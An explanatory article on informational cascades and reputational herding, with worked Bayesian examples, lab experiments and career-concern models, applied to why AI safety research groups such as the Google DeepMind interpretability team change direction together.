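# Informational cascades and reputational herding in research communities

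## Why a whole research field can change direction at once

Informational cascades and reputational herding are two explanations of why people who decide separately so often choose the same thing. Economists developed them around 1990 to account for fads, herd behaviour in investment and similar patterns. They are also relevant to research communities, because groups with different staff, budgets and methods often take up or abandon a line of work at about the same time.

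A recent case comes from AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on narrower safety problems where it could measure its progress, and it called on other researchers to do the same.

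A team at Anthropic, a competing company, was already working in much that way. A synchronized pivot occurs when many organisations change their strategy or research agenda within a short time. Each organisation may have weighed its own evidence and reached the same conclusion, some may have followed others, or they may have acted to protect their standing with the people who judge them. These explanations look much the same from outside, and more than one can apply to a single organisation.

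### Who makes up the field

The organisations devoted to AI safety employed roughly a thousand people in 2025, and they are of a few quite different kinds.

The large AI developers have their own safety teams. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined the work of three of these companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A company team can experiment on models that nobody outside has seen, but its employer also sells the products it examines. Independent non-profits, which have no models to sell, include Redwood Research and METR. Redwood studies AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if an AI system is working against its operators, and METR measures how much AI systems can do on their own. University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, publish in the usual academic way and train people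 whom the other organizations later hire. Some governments are also involved, and the UK AI Security Institute tests new models, sometimes before their release.

Many of these groups depend on philanthropic money, and one funder is far larger than the rest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its funds from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving at $409 million. The other funders for which Manifund has a 2025 figure gave less than $160 million combined, and some of that may be counted twice because it passed through two funders. These figures are partly best guesses, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

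The people in these organisations also know each other. The Google DeepMind team thanked Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research for comments on a draft of its announcement, and listed both among those who had made the same points earlier.

### Visible choices, hidden reasons

Organisations can see most of what the others decide. They publish new research agendas as papers and blog posts, and they advertise jobs in new programmes. Delaney and colleagues mapped the safety research of three companies from outside by reviewing the literature. Funding is visible too. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds keeps a database of the vast majority of its grants, and typically adds a grant within a few months of making it.

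A funder's reasons are harder to find than its grants. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Its staff still saw major benefits in openness, but sharing information had become more burdensome, and they thought they could get similar benefits from explaining their main lines of thought. The forum post *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants be longer than 1 paragraph?* found that the main text was a single paragraph for 23 of the 30 largest grants. A large grant shows that the funder believed in a project, but one paragraph rarely shows what evidence persuaded the funder or how close the decision was.

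Companies have their own reasons for not publishing, many of them mundane. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, most unpublished safety research probably goes unpublished because writing takes time and the results are small improvements. The same essay also raises the concern that the leading laboratories may not publish consistently without better incentives. Companies also withhold some information deliberately. Even *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which invites AI developers to set out their plans, accepts that they may want to keep some steps vague to avoid revealing insights into building more capable systems.

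Some organisations change direction without telling anyone. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanked Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, for writing it and added, "Most people pivot quietly."

A team's published reasons for changing direction are some evidence of why it did so, but rather weak evidence if nothing else supports them. A team that copied its neighbours or moved to please a funder would probably still present the change as its own considered judgement.

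### Private signals and Bayesian updating

Economists distinguish between private signals and social information. A private signal is evidence that one person or organisation has and others cannot see directly, such as a laboratory's unpublished experiment. Social information is what one can infer from others' choices or statements.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, gives the example of transplant patients who refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue turned the same kidneys down. The later patients know that a kidney was refused but not why, and the reason may have applied only to the earlier patient.

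Bayesian updating is the standard rule for combining evidence of both sorts. One starts with a probability and revises it according to how much likelier the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Take a research method that, to begin with, is as likely to be worthwhile as not. A laboratory tries it out with a test that is 70 per cent reliable: a worthwhile method passes 70 per cent of the time, and a worthless one passes 30 per cent of the time. The method passes. The probability that it is worthwhile is now

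(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70.

Next, another laboratory runs its own test, equally reliable and independent of the earlier one. If the method passes again, the probability rises to

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49 / 0.58,

or about 84 per cent. If it fails, the two results cancel exactly and the probability drops back to 50 per cent, as though nobody had tested anything. When all the signals are equally reliable, only the difference between the number of passes and the number of failures counts, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out. Six passes and five failures are worth no more than one pass.

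The 84 per cent figure assumes that both laboratories tested the method. If one ran no test and copied the other, the evidence supports only 70 per cent, but an observer who sees both using the method and assumes both tested it will still arrive at 84. People who watch AI safety organisations from outside are often in that observer's position, and so are the organisations when they watch one another.

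### Cascades, herding and common shocks

An informational cascade occurs when a person's best choice, given what others chose before them, is the same whatever their own private evidence suggests. This can happen without anyone being foolish or timid, because each person reasonably concludes that the earlier choices outweigh a single test of their own.

Reputational herding occurs when people copy a predecessor, contrary to their own information, because observers would otherwise think less of their ability. They may privately expect the choice to turn out badly.

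A common shock is news that reaches everyone at once and moves them the same way without imitation. In *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003) reviewed theory and evidence about investors, firms and analysts. They distinguished reputation from cascades as causes of herding, and treated separately the case in which one person's payoff depends on what others choose.

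Real changes of mind can be hard to classify under one of these headings. In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into separate features that researchers hope to name. In a test by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the tool had done worse than a much simpler method. That was the team's private signal, but they called the results "not enough to pivot on their own". A series of negative findings from parallel projects persuaded them, including those in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

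This does not look like a cascade, because the team used its own result as well as other people's, and the other projects had made their evidence public along with their conclusions. Any other group could read the same papers, so if several had dropped the tool that spring, a common shock would have been enough to explain it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the Google DeepMind post and the five-author paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. The two results support each other because the experiments were different, but they deserve less weight than results from two unconnected groups would.

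Smith and colleagues also speculated that their field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. If they were right, why so many researchers took up the tool needs explaining as much as why some of them dropped it.

### Convergence without imitation

Convergence means only that organisations end up doing the same thing, and imitation is one possible cause. Bikhchandani and colleagues separate the two by comparing two imaginary worlds. In one, people can see the private signals of everyone who chose before them, so evidence accumulates until they eventually settle on the correct choice and all behave alike. In the other, people see only what their predecessors did. They also end up behaving alike, but often make the wrong choice. Someone who arrived late and saw only the uniform behaviour could not tell which world they were in.

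The same survey describes a 1969 street experiment by Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz. People working for the experimenters stood staring up at nothing, and passers-by gathered and stared up too, forming a crowd that looked just like one watching an aircraft.

Imitation does not have to end in error. A small non-profit without the computing power to test the largest models may do well to trust a company team that has tested them, just as a patient trusts a doctor. Deference means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons, and it works as long as the other party has checked them.

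It is also easy to overstate how far a field has converged. In November 2026, about a year after the Google DeepMind announcement, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sorted research on the inner workings of AI models into six orientations. These include both the pragmatic approach and the ambitious programme of full reverse-engineering, which the Google DeepMind team had left. Barez and colleagues hold that no single orientation is best for every purpose. Explaining why this part of the field changed direction therefore requires first establishing how much of it did.

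### What depends on the answer

Outsiders are right to treat agreement among researchers as evidence, provided the researchers reached it separately. If eleven laboratories each run their own 70 per cent reliable test on the same question, the majority verdict will be correct about 92 per cent of the time. If ten of them instead copy the eleventh, all eleven will always agree, which looks more impressive, but they will be correct only 70 per cent of the time, as often as one laboratory working alone. Real fields fall somewhere between these extremes, but a field that copies has fewer independent checks than its headcount suggests, and a field of about a thousand people does not have many to lose.

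The remedy depends on why the field moved together. In an informational cascade, researchers' choices no longer reveal their evidence, but they may have no wish to hide it. They could put it back to use by publishing their test results, especially those that contradict the prevailing choice. Asking them to publish would do much less about reputational herding, because researchers who copy others to protect their reputations have a motive to withhold contrary evidence. Funders and employers would have to change how they judge researchers who leave the majority and turn out to be wrong. If the field moved because of a common shock, there may be nothing to fix, and a funder that pressed organisations to diversify for the sake of independence could push some of them away from the choice the evidence supports.

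## How an informational cascade forms and breaks

Abhijit Banerjee published a model of informational cascades in 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published another that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The simplest version of their model has become the standard example, and it needs no mathematics beyond the Bayesian updating described above.

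### The binary model

Suppose a research method is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Laboratories decide one at a time whether to adopt it, in an order that everyone knows. Before deciding, each laboratory runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability p, where p is more than one half. Each laboratory can see whether each predecessor adopted or rejected the method, but it cannot see any other laboratory's test result. Each wants only to make the right choice and gains nothing by agreeing with the others. A laboratory whose evidence is exactly balanced tosses a coin.

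Suppose the test is 70 per cent reliable, as in the earlier example, and the first three laboratories are Ash, Birch and Cedar. Ash has only its own test to go on, so it adopts the method if it passes and rejects it if it fails. Everyone else can therefore work out Ash's result from its choice.

If Ash adopts the method and Birch's test passes, Birch adopts it too. If Birch's test fails, the two results cancel out and Birch tosses a coin. Once Ash has adopted, Birch therefore adopts a worthwhile method 85 per cent of the time (the 70 per cent of cases in which its test passes, plus half of the other 30) and a worthless one 65 per cent of the time. Birch's adoption is evidence that the method is worthwhile, but weaker evidence than a passed test, because it may have resulted from the coin toss.

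Cedar now sees two adoptions. The chance of that happening is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if the method is worthwhile and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it is worthless. Before Cedar looks at its own test, the probability that the method is worthwhile is therefore

0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753.

This is the public belief, meaning the probability that an observer would assign after seeing only the choices. Then Cedar's own test fails. The probability falls to

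(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.567.

That is still above one half, so Cedar adopts. It would also have adopted if its test had passed, so nobody can infer the result from its choice. The fourth laboratory is in the same position. It starts from a public belief of 0.753, a failed test lowers its own belief to 0.567, and it still adopts, as does every laboratory after it.

A lead of one adoption is not enough to start a cascade, because the next laboratory's own result still affects its choice and a single failed test can cancel the lead. If Ash adopts and Birch rejects, their results cancel and Cedar chooses as if it were first. Only the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections matters. Once that difference reaches plus two, every later laboratory adopts, and once it reaches minus two, every later laboratory rejects. This happens very soon. If each test is right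 70 per cent of the time, the chance that ten laboratories choose without starting a cascade is about 1 in 2,400.

### How often a cascade is wrong

Suppose the method really is worthwhile, and let P be the probability that the laboratories end up in a cascade of adoption. The first two both adopt with probability p(p + 1)/2, which starts the correct cascade. They split with probability p(1 − p), and then the process begins afresh with the same chance P of ending well. So

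P = p(p + 1)/2 + p(1 − p)P,

which gives

P = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

The same formula gives the chance that the laboratories correctly reject a worthless method. The table below compares this chance with the accuracy of a majority vote among eleven laboratories that each ran the test and disclosed the result.

| Reliability of one test | Laboratories in a cascade | Majority of eleven disclosed tests |
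|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.2% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 75.3% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 94.0% | more than 99.9% |

When each test is 70 per cent reliable, a laboratory that can see all its predecessors' choices is right about 75 per cent of the time, however many predecessors there are. That is five points better than if it relied on its own test alone. If the test results were public, a late laboratory would be almost certain to choose correctly, so seeing only the choices provides less than a fifth of the possible gain. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey that this share never exceeds half, however reliable the tests are, and is close to zero when the tests are poor.

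The exact figure depends on how a laboratory with balanced evidence decides. If it always followed its own test instead of tossing a coin, two adoptions would reveal two passes, and the cascade would be right 84.5 per cent of the time. This is one reason some overconfidence can be useful to a group. A laboratory that slightly overrates its own test follows it where a more modest one would toss a coin, so later laboratories learn more from its choice.

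Even then, much depends on luck at the start. Suppose two of the first four tests pass and two fail. Everyone adopts if the passes come first and rejects if the failures do, although the evidence is the same. Economists call this path dependence. Something similar happened in an experiment with music downloads by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe. Separate groups chose among the same songs and could see what others in their own group had downloaded. The groups' popularity rankings had little in common.

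### Fragility and fads

A cascade looks more solid as it grows because each new adopter adds to the apparent agreement, but the evidence behind it stops growing after the first two choices. Every cascade in this model is fragile, meaning that a small amount of new public evidence can overturn established behaviour.

If a thousand laboratories have adopted the method and somebody then publishes a failed test, no more reliable than the private ones, the public belief drops from 0.753 to 0.567. If the next laboratory's own test also fails, its belief falls to 0.36 and it rejects the method. Its choice again depends on its own evidence, so later laboratories can learn from that choice. A published test that is right only 57 per cent of the time would be enough to break the cascade.

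The published result may not reverse adoption, but it makes laboratories rely on their own tests again, and if most of those pass, adoption resumes with better evidence behind it. When Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated a thousand choosers with private signals that were right 75 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of late choosers were in the correct cascade if nothing was published. An average of one public signal per thousand choosers raised this to 86 per cent, and ten raised it to 98 per cent.

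If people conform to avoid punishment, or because a tool is more useful when everyone uses it, each new adopter makes the behaviour harder to dislodge, unlike in an informational cascade.

A cascade can also break because people suspect that circumstances have changed, even if they haven't. In an example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 10 per cent chance that, after a hundred choices, the better option is picked again at random. Half of these new picks give the same option as before, so the better option changes only 5 per cent of the time. Yet the crowd reverses with a probability of a little over 9 per cent. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such swings fads.

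Cascades are fragile, but some shocks are too small to break them. The example above requires quite accurate private signals, of roughly 90 per cent. With tests that are 70 per cent accurate, the public belief would still be about 0.73 after the same scare, and a single failed test would not make a laboratory reject. Laboratories would go back to using their own results only if the chance of a fresh draw were above 21 per cent.

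### Leaders and early announcements

So far every laboratory's test has been equally reliable. Now suppose that Ash's test is 71 per cent reliable, everyone else's is 70 per cent, and everyone knows it. If Ash adopts and Birch's test fails, Birch still puts the probability that the method is worthwhile at just over 51 per cent, so it adopts. The cascade starts after one choice, and the whole field relies on Ash's test. Late laboratories are then right 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent if Ash's test were no better than the rest.

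In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call people in Ash's position fashion leaders. A fashion leader needs only a tiny advantage to have this effect. If Ash's test had been slightly worse than the others, Birch would always have followed its own test, and everyone after Birch would have been better off.

Laboratories that copied a much better informed leader would be right far more often than if they copied their equals. If the leader's test were right 90 per cent of the time, they would be too. A company's safety team that has studied models nobody else can use may be such a leader. Whether smaller groups should follow it depends on how much better its evidence is on the particular question, which they will often find hard to judge.

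Some courts have had their senior members vote last. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some US Navy courts still do something similar.

By the same reasoning, public information can make later laboratories less accurate. Suppose that, before Ash chooses, somebody announces the result of a test that is 71 per cent reliable. Every laboratory should follow the announcement whatever its own 70 per cent test shows. Ash and Birch each gain a point of accuracy. Without the announcement, Cedar would have been right 74 per cent of the time and later laboratories about 75 per cent, but with it they all drop to 71. An announcement that was right more than about 75 per cent of the time would have helped the late choosers too.

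Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested that health authorities should hesitate before releasing sketchy early findings, and mentioned the enthusiasm for oat bran after reports that it lowered cholesterol. Once a cascade has begun, though, they favored releasing such findings. People's choices no longer reveal new information by then, so a public signal adds information without displacing any. A weak result can therefore do harm at the start of a research area but help once everybody agrees.

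### Conditions that weaken cascades

Economists have since relaxed most of the binary model's assumptions. Some of these changes make cascades rarer or less harmful, but each may or may not apply to a research organisation.

Graded choice can prevent a cascade. If laboratories could commit any amount of effort to a method, and others could see the amount, any difference in a test result would show up as a difference in commitment. Later laboratories could then work out the results, and evidence would keep accumulating. A few intermediate options may not be enough, however. Suppose a laboratory can commit fully, halfway or not at all, and its loss is the square of the gap between its commitment and the ideal one. With a 70 per cent test, following the result gives an expected loss of 0.3, while committing halfway gives 0.25 whatever the test shows. Ash therefore commits halfway, which reveals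 nothing about its result, and everybody copies it. With five levels of commitment instead of three, the typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if the tests are only 51 per cent reliable, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that even 49 levels are no improvement.

Research organisations make graded choices, since a laboratory can put one person on a method or twenty. But outsiders often see only that a team has taken up an agenda, so to them the choice is effectively yes or no. Funders' grant databases are more informative because they show amounts.

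Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that a sequence of choosers is certain to settle on the right answer only if private signals can be arbitrarily strong. If they can, then however many people have adopted the wrong answer, someone will eventually receive evidence strong enough to outweigh all their choices. That person chooses differently, and others take notice because they know the evidence must have been strong. If signals have an upper limit, the crowd can settle on the wrong answer permanently. Even without a limit, learning can be extremely slow when strong signals are rare, so the practical difference may be small.

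A laboratory sometimes does get evidence of this kind, for example from an experiment that plainly fails, but it has to run the experiment first. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if private signals take even a little money or effort to acquire, people eventually stop acquiring them, and then it no longer matters how strong the signals might have been. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for research, because a laboratory that expects to adopt the method whatever the test shows has little reason to spend months on the test.

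A cascade can also break when earlier adopters' results become known, because those results can reveal a bad choice. Growers in one New Mexico village took up a hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as their old seed. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that adoption rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent within two years, after the villagers decided that the new maize tasted worse.

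Outcomes are only visible for options that somebody has tried, though. Suppose one option has a possible payoff of 1 and another a possible payoff of 2. If early choosers try the first and find that it works, everybody may stick with it and never discover whether the second was better. A research community has the same problem with directions it neglects, because they produce no results. In AI safety the most important outcomes also arrive late. Researchers can find out fairly quickly whether a tool works on today's models, but they may have to commit to a safeguard long before they know whether it holds against much more capable ones.

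Letting people choose when to act can easily encourage cascades, even though nobody has to decide before they are ready. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, studied investors who could choose any amount to invest. When the investors moved in a fixed order, cascades disappeared, in line with the argument about graded choice. When they could move whenever they liked, cascades came back, because waiting has a cost and at some point investors would rather commit with little information than wait for more.

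Chari and Kehoe also let the investors tell one another their private signals. When the investors acted in a fixed order, they reported their signals truthfully and no cascade formed. Cascades formed again when investors could choose when to act and had a small advantage for moving early. Research organisations nearly always choose their own timing, and being early often brings credit, so cascades could plausibly form among them even when they can share private information.

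Being free to choose when to act could also explain why changes come in bursts. In a model by Zhang, described in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, nobody knows exactly how well informed the others are. Everyone waits to see what the others do, and the best-informed person acts first because they have the least to learn from waiting. All the others then immediately do the same. From outside, this would look like a synchronized change, although it rested on one person's evidence.

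These conditions make a full cascade unlikely on questions that several groups can test cheaply and publish on, such as whether a tool beats a simpler method. A cascade is easier to imagine when laboratories are deciding which broad agenda to pursue, because they announce the decision as a yes or no, cannot test it in a few months and may wait years for the outcome. Sharing some private information would not necessarily prevent one. In one extension of the binary model, each person sees all previous choices and the private signal of the person immediately before them, but mistaken cascades still form and can last forever.

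### Do people follow others too much or too little?

The model assumes people who calculate perfectly, so economists have tested it on people who do not. Anderson and Holt devised the standard experiment in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns without telling the participants which. Each participant in turn drew a ball privately, then publicly predicted which urn it came from, having heard all the earlier predictions. They paid the participants who were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early predictions leaned far enough one way to start one.

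In Anderson and Holt's experiment, participants in groups of six each saw a ball that indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time. When their own ball contradicted an established cascade, they went with the ball more than a quarter of the time.

Short sequences also end too soon to show what happens after a cascade forms. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the same game with 20 or 40 people in a row. A cascade formed in all 322 sequences, and in 297 of them somebody later broke it. In 84 per cent of the breaks, the person's own ball had contradicted the cascade, so later participants could learn something useful from a break. When a cascade on the other answer replaced the broken one, the change was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

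People might break cascades because they give too much weight to their own evidence. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) combined data from 13 cascade experiments and worked out which choice had paid best in each situation. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. When following others was the better choice, participants earned 53 per cent of what they could have, which Weizsäcker notes is only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

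In the binary model, after Cedar sees two adoptions and its own test fails, the odds that its test is wrong are about 1.3 to one. Someone who calculated perfectly would adopt, but Weizsäcker's average participant would reject, revealing the test result to everyone who chooses later.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found the same bias against following others but thought he had overstated it. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the participants what it was. Using the true values and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues found that participants followed others in 60 per cent of the situations where they should have, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis. Participants began to contradict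 their own signal when it had a 61 per cent chance of being wrong (odds of about 1.6 to one). They earned 87 per cent of the possible payoff when they should have followed others and 93 per cent when they should have trusted their own signal, a much smaller failure than Weizsäcker had found.

These experiments gave most participants signals of similar quality and mainly tested whether people followed others at all. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) tested whether people follow others too much. Seven participants, whose signals were 67 per cent reliable, made public guesses in turn. Eight others watched and then guessed privately, with signals that were 57, 67 or 86 per cent reliable.

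Participants with 86 per cent signals should always have followed their own signal. However long a run of identical guesses was, it contained at most as much evidence as two 67 per cent signals. Two such signals together give odds of four to one, while a single 86 per cent signal gives six to one. Yet when the guesses against their signal outnumbered those in favour by four or more, the average participant with an 86 per cent signal went with the majority. These participants would have earned more if they had not seen anyone else's guesses.

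Those with the weakest signals did the reverse. Faced with one contrary guess, they followed it only slightly more often than their own signal, although the incentive to follow it was 1.75 times as strong. Roughly a third of people learned well from others, a third copied too much and a third relied too heavily on their own signals.

Further experiments by March and Ziegelmeyer suggest why well-informed participants followed the others. Participants tended to treat each public guess as if it revealed another private signal, although most of the later guesses were copies. They did so even when they knew the guesses came from a computer programmed to choose rationally. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found something similar when four people chose at once in each round. Participants hardly accounted for the four having all watched the same predecessors, and on average they would have done better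 to ignore the others altogether.

Copying can also help in a way that the binary model leaves out. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of eight participants to identify an urn over 20 rounds. Every participant drew a ball in each round, and each ball was 60 per cent reliable. In one version, everyone could see all the balls that the group had drawn. In another, they could also see one another's past guesses.

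Other participants' guesses added no information beyond what the balls showed, so seeing them should have made no difference, but it raised the share of correct guesses by about 5 per cent on average. The gain was clearest when the numbers of red and green balls were close, with the share of participants choosing the leading colour rising from 73 to 79 per cent. When one colour was far ahead, seeing the guesses had little effect.

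The guesses of seven others helped participants here correct some of their mistakes in counting and judging the evidence. Laboratories that have all read the same papers may benefit in the same way from one another's conclusions.

But when Agranov and colleagues hid the balls and showed only the guesses, groups of eight did no better than groups of four, so adding people helps much less when nobody can see what they know.

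People therefore follow others too little when their own evidence is weak and they have seen only one or two choices, and too much when their own evidence is strong but many people before them have chosen the opposite. An established laboratory in a busy field is more often in the second situation, because it can see what many other laboratories have chosen and usually knows more about its own experiments than it could learn from their choices.

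Urn games are a crude model of a research organisation, whose staff can argue over a decision for weeks and ask other groups for their reasons. The games also leave out the pressure most researchers feel to avoid being wrong alone, since the experimenters paid participants for being right and no participant risked losing a job or a grant.

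## How concern for reputation makes people copy each other

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Economists call the incentive behind this "career concerns", meaning that people act so that employers, funders or peers will think highly of their ability.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how career concerns can lead managers to copy one another and ignore substantial private information. One of their examples was the US stock market shortly before the October 1987 crash. As Random Economist's *Discussion* (2011) retells it, professionals generally thought prices were too high, but few wanted to sell because anyone who sold while the market kept rising would stand out, whereas anyone who held on through a fall would have made the same mistake as many others.

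### Two managers and a labour market

In the model, two managers, Anna and then Ben, decide whether to invest in a project. Each is either smart or dumb, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which. Each receives a private signal that the project is good or bad. A smart manager's signal is informative, and a dumb manager's is noise. Ben sees Anna's choice but not her signal.

Everyone later learns whether the project was good. Employers then revise their opinion of each manager's ability based on the two managers' choices and the outcome. The managers care only about that opinion, and a successful project earns them nothing directly.

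Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because some of what decides a project's success is unpredictable even to the best informed, while dumb managers' mistakes are unrelated. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, describes smart managers as observing "a piece of the same truth". In the simplest version of the model, two smart managers always receive the same signal.

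Suppose that half of all managers are smart and that the project is as likely to succeed as to fail. Smart managers' signals are right 80 per cent of the time and dumb managers' signals 50 per cent, so an average manager's signal is right 65 per cent of the time. Anna has nobody to copy and does best by following her signal. If she turns out to be right, employers raise their estimate of the probability that she is smart from 0.50 to 0.62, and if she turns out to be wrong, they lower it to 0.29.

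Ben's reputation depends on Anna as well. If employers can work out both signals from the two choices, they will assign these probabilities to Ben being smart:

| | Ben was right | Ben was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's signal agreed with his | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Anna's signal contradicted his | 0.53 | 0.13 |

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager's reputation suffers very little if a colleague makes the same mistake, but making it alone ruins him. Two smart managers always agree, while any other pair agrees only some of the time. Agreement is therefore evidence that both are smart, even when both are wrong, so employers blame much of a shared failure on bad luck. Scharfstein and Stein called this "sharing the blame".

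### Why Ben copies Anna

Suppose Anna invests and Ben's signal is bad. The two signals cancel out, so Ben thinks success and failure are equally likely. If he declines, he reveals that his signal contradicted Anna's. His reputation will then end up at 0.53 if the project fails and 0.13 if it succeeds, an average of 0.33. If he invests and employers conclude that his signal was good, he can expect about 0.56, the average of 0.65 and 0.46, so he invests.

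Employers who understand Ben's position will realise that he invests regardless of his signal. They therefore learn nothing about him from his choice and leave their estimate at 0.50 however the project turns out, which is still much better for him than 0.33. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, write that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability.

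Any managers who choose later also copy Anna for the same reason, so each is right only as often as she is, 65 per cent of the time. In the binary cascade model, later choosers with independent signals of that quality would be right about 69 per cent of the time, because they would also use some of Ben's evidence.

The model explains why Ben ignores his signal better than it explains why he copies Anna. Moreno de Barreda points out that Ben could equally well do the opposite of Anna every time. If employers expected that, his choice would again reveal nothing. Copying is more natural, since Anna's investment makes success more likely, but the managers' concern for reputation does not by itself rule out doing the opposite.

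Bikhchandani and Sharma describe reputational herds as fragile because they rest on so little information. How fragile they are depends on how blame is shared. A published test that was right 57 per cent of the time could break the cascade described earlier, but in Ben's case the test would have to be right about 88 per cent of the time. A less accurate test would not make him confident enough of failure for the possible gain from being right alone to outweigh the danger of being wrong alone.

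### Do smart people's mistakes have to coincide?

Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would copy each other only if smart managers' errors were correlated. They found that if smart managers erred independently, a manager would gain nothing by hiding a bad signal.

A 2000 comment by Ottaviani and Sørensen, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this holds only in a special case. When errors are independent, Anna's signal no longer affects how employers judge Ben's. They rate him at 0.62 if his own signal seems to have been right and at 0.29 if it seems to have been wrong. He therefore wants to appear to have foreseen the actual outcome, so he chooses whichever outcome he thinks more likely.

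If success and failure start out equally likely and Ben's signal contradicts Anna's, the evidence is balanced. Ben is then in the same position as Birch, the laboratory that tossed a coin, and gains nothing by copying. If success was even slightly more likely to begin with, he copies Anna's investment despite his bad signal.

Scharfstein and Stein considered only the case where success and failure are equally likely, because they wanted a manager's signal to carry no information about the manager's own ability. When success is more likely than failure, smart managers receive good signals more often than dumb ones do, so a manager who receives a bad signal has reason to doubt his own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen object that the assumption serves no clear purpose, and that it cannot hold for Ben even if it holds for Anna. Once Anna has invested, the probability of success is 0.65, and a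 bad signal lowers the probability that Ben is smart from 0.50 to 0.45. A manager whose signal conflicts with a predecessor's choice therefore has reason to doubt his own ability even when managers' errors are uncorrelated.

Starting from exactly even odds only delays herding. If Anna and Ben both invest on good signals, the next manager will invest even if her own signal is bad. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that in a long enough sequence, managers with independent signals are certain to herd for the sake of reputation, whatever the starting odds.

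The comment also gives conditions under which the cascade model and the reputational model predict exactly the same choices in the same order. Suppose that signals are independent, can only be good or bad, and are equally reliable in both directions, and that a success gains as much as a failure loses. Someone who wants the best return should then invest whenever success is more likely than failure. Someone who wants to look smart follows the same rule, because picking the likelier outcome gives the best chance of seeming to have been right. Under these conditions, nobody could tell from the choices alone which motive was at work.

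Scharfstein and Stein (2000) published a two-page reply in the same issue. A small change to the original example is enough to check the correction with arithmetic. The starting odds are still even and the errors still independent, but one signal in ten is now inconclusive, for smart and dumb managers alike. Anna invests on a good signal and tosses a coin if her signal is inconclusive. Her investment is therefore slightly weaker evidence of success than before, so after a bad signal Ben puts the chance of success at 48 per cent. If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, he should decline. He invests anyway, because employers judge a failed investor less harshly when the investor may have had no clear evidence.

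### An example in which the two models part

The equivalence no longer holds when the gain from success and the loss from failure differ in size. For example, the managers could be the same as before, with independent errors and only good or bad signals, but with a 55 per cent initial chance of success, a gain of 1 from success and a loss of 1.5 from failure. Investing is then profitable on average only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent.

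Anna receives a good signal, which raises the probability of success to 69 per cent, and she invests. Ben's signal is bad. It cancels hers, and he is back at 55 per cent. His expected return from investing is

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1.5 = −0.125.

Somebody paid by results would decline. Ben, who cares about his reputation, works out what employers will think of him. If they take him to have had a good signal, he expects

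0.55 × 0.615 + 0.45 × 0.286 = 0.467.

If he declines and so reveals the bad signal, he expects

0.55 × 0.286 + 0.45 × 0.615 = 0.434.

He invests, which gives whoever owns the money an expected loss of 0.125. Once employers realise that he would have invested whichever signal he received, his reputation stays at 0.50, so he has a stronger reason to copy Anna.

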